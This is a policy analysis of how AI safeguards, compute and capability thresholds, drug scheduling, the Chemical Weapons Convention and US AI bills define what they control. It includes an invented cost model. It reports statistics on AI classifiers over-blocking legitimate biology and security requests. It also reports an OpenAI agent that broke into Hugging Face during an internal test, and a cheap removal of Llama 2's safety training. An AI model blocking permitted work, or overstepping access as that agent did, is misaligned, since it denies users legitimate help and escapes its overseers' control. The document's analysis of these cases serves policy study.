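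Anthropic has since narrowed the class of requests it blocks. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that biology blocks had fallen by about 85%, although virology and toxicology remained off limits. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests and about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 started from the August level, biology blocks are now at about 9% of the June rate (0.15 × 0.6). Anthropic says the newest safeguards are as robust as the previous ones. If the August change did not weaken protection either, roughly nine in ten of the original biology blocks were unnecessary.

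These figures count all blocks, so they do not measure how often the classifiers are wrong. Anthropic has published false-refusal rates for a separate safeguard, the models' own refusals. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports how often each model refused harmless requests on sensitive topics: 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates come from Anthropic's own test requests, which may differ considerably from a working toxicologist's questions.

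Loosening a safeguard is risky when a model cannot reliably tell an attacker from a defender. In tests without the extra production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but it also refused malicious requests the least often. Anthropic then released it with a temporarily wider safety margin in its cyber classifiers and accepted more false positives while it worked to reduce them.

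Finer definitions can sometimes help. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model's classifiers allow people to analyze source code but not to look for vulnerabilities in binaries, the finished programs that computers run. Source code is a proxy for permission, since a program's owner usually has the code and an intruder often does not. The proxy can let intruders through, because anyone can read the source of an open-source program, and it can block legitimate work, because security firms often examine binaries at a client's request. Mowshowitz also asked why Fable needed much stricter biology safeguards than Opus 5 if the two were about equally capable. Opus 5.5 later got those stricter safeguards.

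### Access for vetted users

Anthropic exempts users with a legitimate need instead of exempting particular requests. It first released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, which it runs in collaboration with the US government. By November the company had widened access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply through its Cyber and Life Sciences Verification Programs.

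The admission criteria are standards rather than rules. In its 2024 plans for access controls, Anthropic named two criteria, an applicant's "overall trustworthiness" and "the beneficial nature of their use-case", but gave no test or list for either. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes the cyber program as open to verified professionals and the life sciences program as open to organizations whose research the safeguards impede. A biologist working alone therefore seems less likely to get access than a security tester, much as the paperwork for studying Schedule I drugs deters people at small institutions.

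Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cyber program, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. This exempts a particular use, much as drug rules exempt finished paints. Companies can have their own code checked, while attackers have a harder time turning the scanner into a general hacking tool.

OpenAI opened a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for their teams. Toh and Jain (2026) propose a general version of such schemes in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The lowest tier, for learning, would allow anonymous use. The middle tier, for research and development, would require registration and add identity checks as capability rises. The highest tier, for the most capable systems, would admit only vetted organizations,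 with full logging and revocable access. Each company now admits its own customers, but under this proposal outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes would run the tiers.

Being left out of these programs is becoming a bigger disadvantage for defenders. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 software flaws that were already public, according to Help Net Security. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%, about 150 fewer. Defenders outside the programs can't expect even the lower rate, because Anthropic sends most cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8. Admitting firms also creates a risk, since anyone who steals an approved firm's account gets the less restricted model.

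Governments can also override a company's criteria. The Cremieux post reports that soon after Fable 5 launched in June, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and that Anthropic took the model down. It was available again by August. The directive put nationality ahead of any finding about a user's trustworthiness or purpose.

### Capability as a legal trigger

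Many critics of compute thresholds would prefer legal triggers based on what a model can do, which is more closely tied to the danger. The main objection is that capability is hard to prove. Test results arrive too late for a developer that needs to know in advance whether it is covered, and experts testing the same model can give it scores as different as 0 and 3. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

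A legal trigger would also reward weak testing. If duties begin when tests find a dangerous ability, a company that tests more thoroughly is more likely to be regulated. A developer can avoid the duties by giving the model too little time or too few tools during tests, and outsiders may not be able to tell. Companies' voluntary frameworks create some of the same incentive, but they carry no fines.

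One reply is to have someone other than the developer do the testing. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the consultancy Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, though Anthropic made the final decision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors with access to confidential information, so that companies are no longer "checking their own homework". It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. An audit can therefore improve confidence in a capability finding today, but a court would still have to take part of the company's evidence on trust, and the term "significantly"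 would be no more precise.

Toh and Jain compare ways of assigning models to tiers. Developers can do it quickly, but without independent verification. Statutory thresholds have authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that certifies each assignment against published evaluations. This gives the vague words an official interpretation, as the DEA's published lists do for part of the fentanyl class, but it delays release.

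Legislators could also reverse the burden of proof. A threshold on a coarse measure such as training compute would serve as a first filter, and a developer whose model exceeded it would have to keep the safeguards until it showed that the model lacked the ability. A developer that tested poorly would then remain subject to the rule instead of being exempt. Anthropic's treatment of CB-1 is a voluntary version of this. The approach would still miss capable models below the threshold and keep safeguards on some harmless models above it, so how burdensome it is depends heavily on how many lawful requests the safeguards block.

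A capability finding for a model with published weights would have to be based on the model without its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. A legal test based on such a model's answers on release day would measure a protection that any downloader could remove, and the developer could not withdraw the copies afterwards.

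## Which kind of definition costs less, and when?

Every control definition misses some harmful items, catches some lawful ones and takes money to run. A simple model adds these up:

Total cost = (harmful items missed × harm from each) + (lawful items caught × burden on each) + administration

Evasion raises the first term. An exemption lowers the second, but it raises the first if harmful items pass through it.

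### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and it leaves out the work of administering the rules. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 items are harmful. A narrow rule, such as a named list, misses 6 of them on the day it takes effect. Sellers then redesign 10 more to avoid the rule, so it misses 16 in total. It also burdens 5 lawful items. A broad rule, such as a structural class, burdens 300 lawful items but misses only 2 harmful ones, even after sellers have had time to look for gaps.

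Switching from the narrow rule to the broad one stops 14 more harmful items and burdens 295 more lawful ones. The broad rule is better if missing one harmful item is worse than burdening about 21 lawful ones (295 ÷ 14). A legislator who overlooked evasion would count 6 misses under the narrow rule and 2 under the broad one, and would put the break-even point at about 74 (295 ÷ 4).

Suppose 250 of the 300 lawful users can get a quick exemption that removes four fifths of their burden. The total burden falls from 300 to 100, and the break-even point falls to about 7 (95 ÷ 14). If the exemption also lets through 3 more harmful items, the break-even point rises to about 9 (95 ÷ 11).

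The last three columns of the table give the total cost, in burdens, for three values of one harm.

| Rule | Harmful items missed | Total burden | One harm = 5 burdens | One harm = 30 | One harm = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 16 | 5 | 85 | 485 | 1,605 |
| Broad | 2 | 300 | 310 | 360 | 500 |
| Broad, with a quick exemption | 2 | 100 | 110 | 160 | 300 |
| Broad, with an exemption that lets 3 harmful items through | 5 | 100 | 125 | 250 | 600 |

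An exemption that never lets anything harmful through is always better than the broad rule alone. The exemption that does let some harm through avoids 200 burdens but allows 3 harms, so it is worth having only if one harm is less bad than about 67 burdens. For a nerve agent, where one harm might outweigh thousands of burdens, allowing even a few harms would be worse than all the paperwork the exemption avoided.

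Harm and burden have no common unit, so nobody can say exactly how many delayed research projects equal one death. Often it is enough to know which side of the break-even point a case is on, which is easy to judge for sarin but hard for a graphics card.

The example also assumes that covering a harmful item prevents the harm. If control works only half the time, the break-even point between the narrow rule and the plain broad one doubles to about 42. Laws that only require companies to publish a plan or report an incident probably prevent a much smaller share of harms than a ban, but they also burden people less.

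The broad rule would be harder to administer. The narrow rule covers 9 items, 4 of them harmful, while the broad rule covers 318, of which 18 are harmful. Officials would have about 35 times as many cases to screen, and only about one in 18 would be harmful. Unless the legislature hired more staff, screening would get worse and more harmful items would be wrongly exempted.

The choice between a broad and a narrow definition depends mostly on how many substitutes sellers have and how many lawful items resemble the harmful ones. Fentanyl sellers had many close substitutes with almost no lawful users, which favors a class definition. By contrast, many lawful products resembled the targets of the 2013 definition of intrusion software, because ordinary security tools work much like spyware.

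### How fast each line can move

A regulator who can redraw a narrow line quickly has less need for a broad one. Suppose the 10 redesigned items fall outside the narrow rule at an even pace over a year, and officials bring them back under control every six months. The narrow rule then misses between 6 and 11 items at any time, or 8.5 on average, and the broad rule is better only if one harm outweighs about 45 burdens instead of 21. Officials can move some lines in only one direction, so they can correct only one kind of mistake.

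| Line | Who can move it | Direction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US temporary drug scheduling | DEA | Adds only | At least 30 days' notice; usually more than a year in practice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | Member states | Both | About a year if no state objects |
| EU AI Act compute threshold | European Commission | Both | Three to six months after the Commission adopts the change |
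| FRONTIER Act thresholds (bill) | A Commerce Department official | Up only | Review at least every two years, then at least 180 days |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition | Energy Secretary proposes, Congress approves | Both | As long as a new law takes |

For a temporary scheduling order, the US government considers only three of the eight factors that permanent scheduling requires: the pattern of abuse, the scale of abuse and the risk to public health. The DEA must announce the order at least 30 days in advance, according to *Section 1308.49*, LegalFix's copy of the regulation. The order lasts two years and can be extended by one year if the DEA has begun permanent scheduling.

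In principle, a temporary control suits an uncertain danger because officials can act on limited evidence and the control ends unless they find more. But Congress had extended the temporary order on fentanyl-related substances 10 times by June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, for an average of less than seven months each time. Congress could have used any of these extensions to adjust the definition or add a quick way to exempt harmless substances, but it did neither, even when it made control of the class permanent in 2025.

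Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention has one procedure for amending the treaty and an easier one for changing its lists of chemicals. An amendment takes effect only if a majority of all member states vote for it, none vote against it, and every state that voted for it ratifies it. In practice, this makes the treaty's ban, which is defined by purpose, almost impossible to change. That does little harm, because the ban already covers chemicals nobody has invented yet.

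A change to the lists takes effect without a vote of the full membership if the Executive Council recommends it and no state objects. If any state objects, the proposal goes to the next annual conference. The Council has 90 days to make its recommendation, states have another 90 to object, and an approved change takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces it. States can use this procedure to add or remove a chemical.

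One objection delayed the novichok amendment by about eight months. Three countries proposed the change on October 16, 2018, and the Council approved it on January 14, 2019, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia objected on April 9, a few days before the deadline, according to CBW Events (2019). Without that objection, the change could have taken effect in about mid-October 2019. Instead, it took effect 600 days after the proposal, on June 7, 2020, the date announced in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

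The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date. The Commission does this by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, and either can extend that period to six. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold and add benchmarks to it. It cannot rewrite the functional definition of "high-impact capabilities", but that wording needs fewer updates. A threshold that the Commission can change within a year gives developers less certainty than one fixed by statute.

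The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and its revenue and spending tiers, but not lower them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, pointed this out soon after the bill was introduced.

The bill's criteria fit badly with the restriction. The Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are mostly a reason to lower the threshold. Even on a slow estimate, the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, or about ninefold between two-yearly reviews. The Under Secretary could conclude that the threshold was missing dangerous models and have no power to lower it.

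The argument for allowing only increases is that it stops an agency from extending its own reach and lets officials release small companies as computing gets cheaper. But any decrease would need an act of Congress. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill as introduced would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk reporting, audits and incidents, so they could not fill the gap. Trahan's planned rewrite would relax this, but its text had not appeared by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

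The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also starts with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition by rule, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution must pass both chambers and go to the president, so changing the definition this way would require the same process as passing a bill.

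The Secretary's power is broader than the FRONTIER Act's in one respect, because the Secretary could propose a lower number or replace compute with a test of capability. But the power seems unlikely to be used. The senators introduced the bill in September 2025 and were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote a year later (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and a new definition probably would too.

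The US drug rules and the FRONTIER Act make opposite mistakes hard to fix. Harmless substances stay in Schedule I because the fast procedure can only add to it, while dangerous models would stay outside the FRONTIER Act because its procedure can only raise the threshold. If the danger is severe and sellers or developers adapt quickly, the drug rules have the better default. But they also need a fast procedure for removing harmless substances, and an expiry date can't replace it if Congress keeps renewing the control without reviewing it.

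### Definitions in layers

Many laws use more than one definition. If an item only has to meet one of them to be covered, the second definition adds coverage. If it has to meet both, the second reduces the burden on lawful users but leaves more of the harmful items uncovered.

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the "either" form, with a ban by purpose that covers chemicals its lists omit. In the invented example, suppose that adding a purpose ban to the narrow rule prevents the harm from half of the 16 missed items. The ban adds almost no burden, because lawful users already have a lawful purpose. The plain broad rule would then be preferable only if one harm outweighed about 49 burdens (295 ÷ 6), compared with 21 without the ban. Half may be too high an estimate, since the Convention's ban did not prevent the poisonings of Skripal or Navalny. Such a ban probably restrains a chemical company,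 which could lose its customers, insurers and license, more than an intelligence service that expects to deny involvement.

Applying a cheap numeric filter before a capability test is an example of the "both" form. Suppose a compute threshold selects 200 of the 1,000 models, including 12 of the 20 harmful ones. Developers then run 200 tests instead of 1,000, but even a perfect test misses the 8 harmful models that the filter excluded. If a lower threshold would select 400 models, 18 of them harmful, the extra 200 tests would find 6 more harmful models. The lower threshold is therefore worthwhile if missing one harmful model is worse than running about 33 more tests, which is more likely when each test costs little.

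The compute threshold in the American bills may already be too high to work as a filter, given that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The EU's law partly avoids this problem by letting the Commission designate models below the law's own threshold.

#### A filter in the wrong place

A filter saves money only if the next step, such as testing or writing an annual risk report, costs money for everyone who reaches it. Filtering before an emergency order saves no money, because the order affects only the developer who receives it.

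The FRONTIER Act nevertheless limits its emergency power to models that meet the compute threshold. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office says the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could not do this to a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, even with the same evidence about it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose-based ban has no comparable threshold.

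Extending the emergency power to all foundation models would add little burden. The main objection is that small developers would face a possible federal shutdown order, which might deter some investors. But the bill already limits the power quite tightly. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, the Secretary has to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer can go to court.

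#### Too many conditions

Every condition that an item must meet is another way out. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill has several conditions:

- training the system cost more than $100 million in computing;
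- the company offers the system to others;
- the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year;
- for the duty to report an incident, the incident happened outside structured testing.

Each condition is easy to defend by itself, but if each held for 80% of the dangerous cases, independently of the rest, all four would hold for only 41%. The revenue condition is particularly awkward because a newly released system has no revenue from the previous year. Unless successive versions count as one system, a company that replaces its models every few months might never be covered.

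The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill as described would probably have exempted this incident on both grounds.

Removing a condition can repair this kind of gap. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act relied on revenue alone, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that a well-funded laboratory with no sales could have trained frontier models without having any duties under it. The version that was introduced has no revenue test for its lowest tier, so the duties to publish basic information and report incidents begin once training crosses the compute threshold.

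#### Layers without consequences

Some layers only produce documents. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a developer above the compute threshold would have to take part in a federal testing program and hand over its code, training data or model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. The program would then issue a formal report on the risks. But no test result would block a release under the bill, so a developer that cooperated could still sell a model that did badly.

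The bill's stated aim is to give Congress evidence for later laws, and the testing could be valuable for that. The Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system within 360 days, including ways to keep up with better algorithms. But the test would be mostly a formality as a control on any particular model, unless public or political pressure made the developer wait. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

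A layer can also fail for lack of staff. The FRONTIER Act makes its Under Secretary responsible for reviewing the thresholds, licensing the outside organizations that assess the largest developers, and reading their reports. According to the LessWrong post on the bill's implementing office, the earlier draft authorized $100 million a year and special hiring powers for an existing federal AI center, but the introduced bill gives the new office neither. Several of the office's regulations would be due within 180 days. Developers would bear the full cost of the audits and reports from the start, even if the office had no staff qualified to read them.
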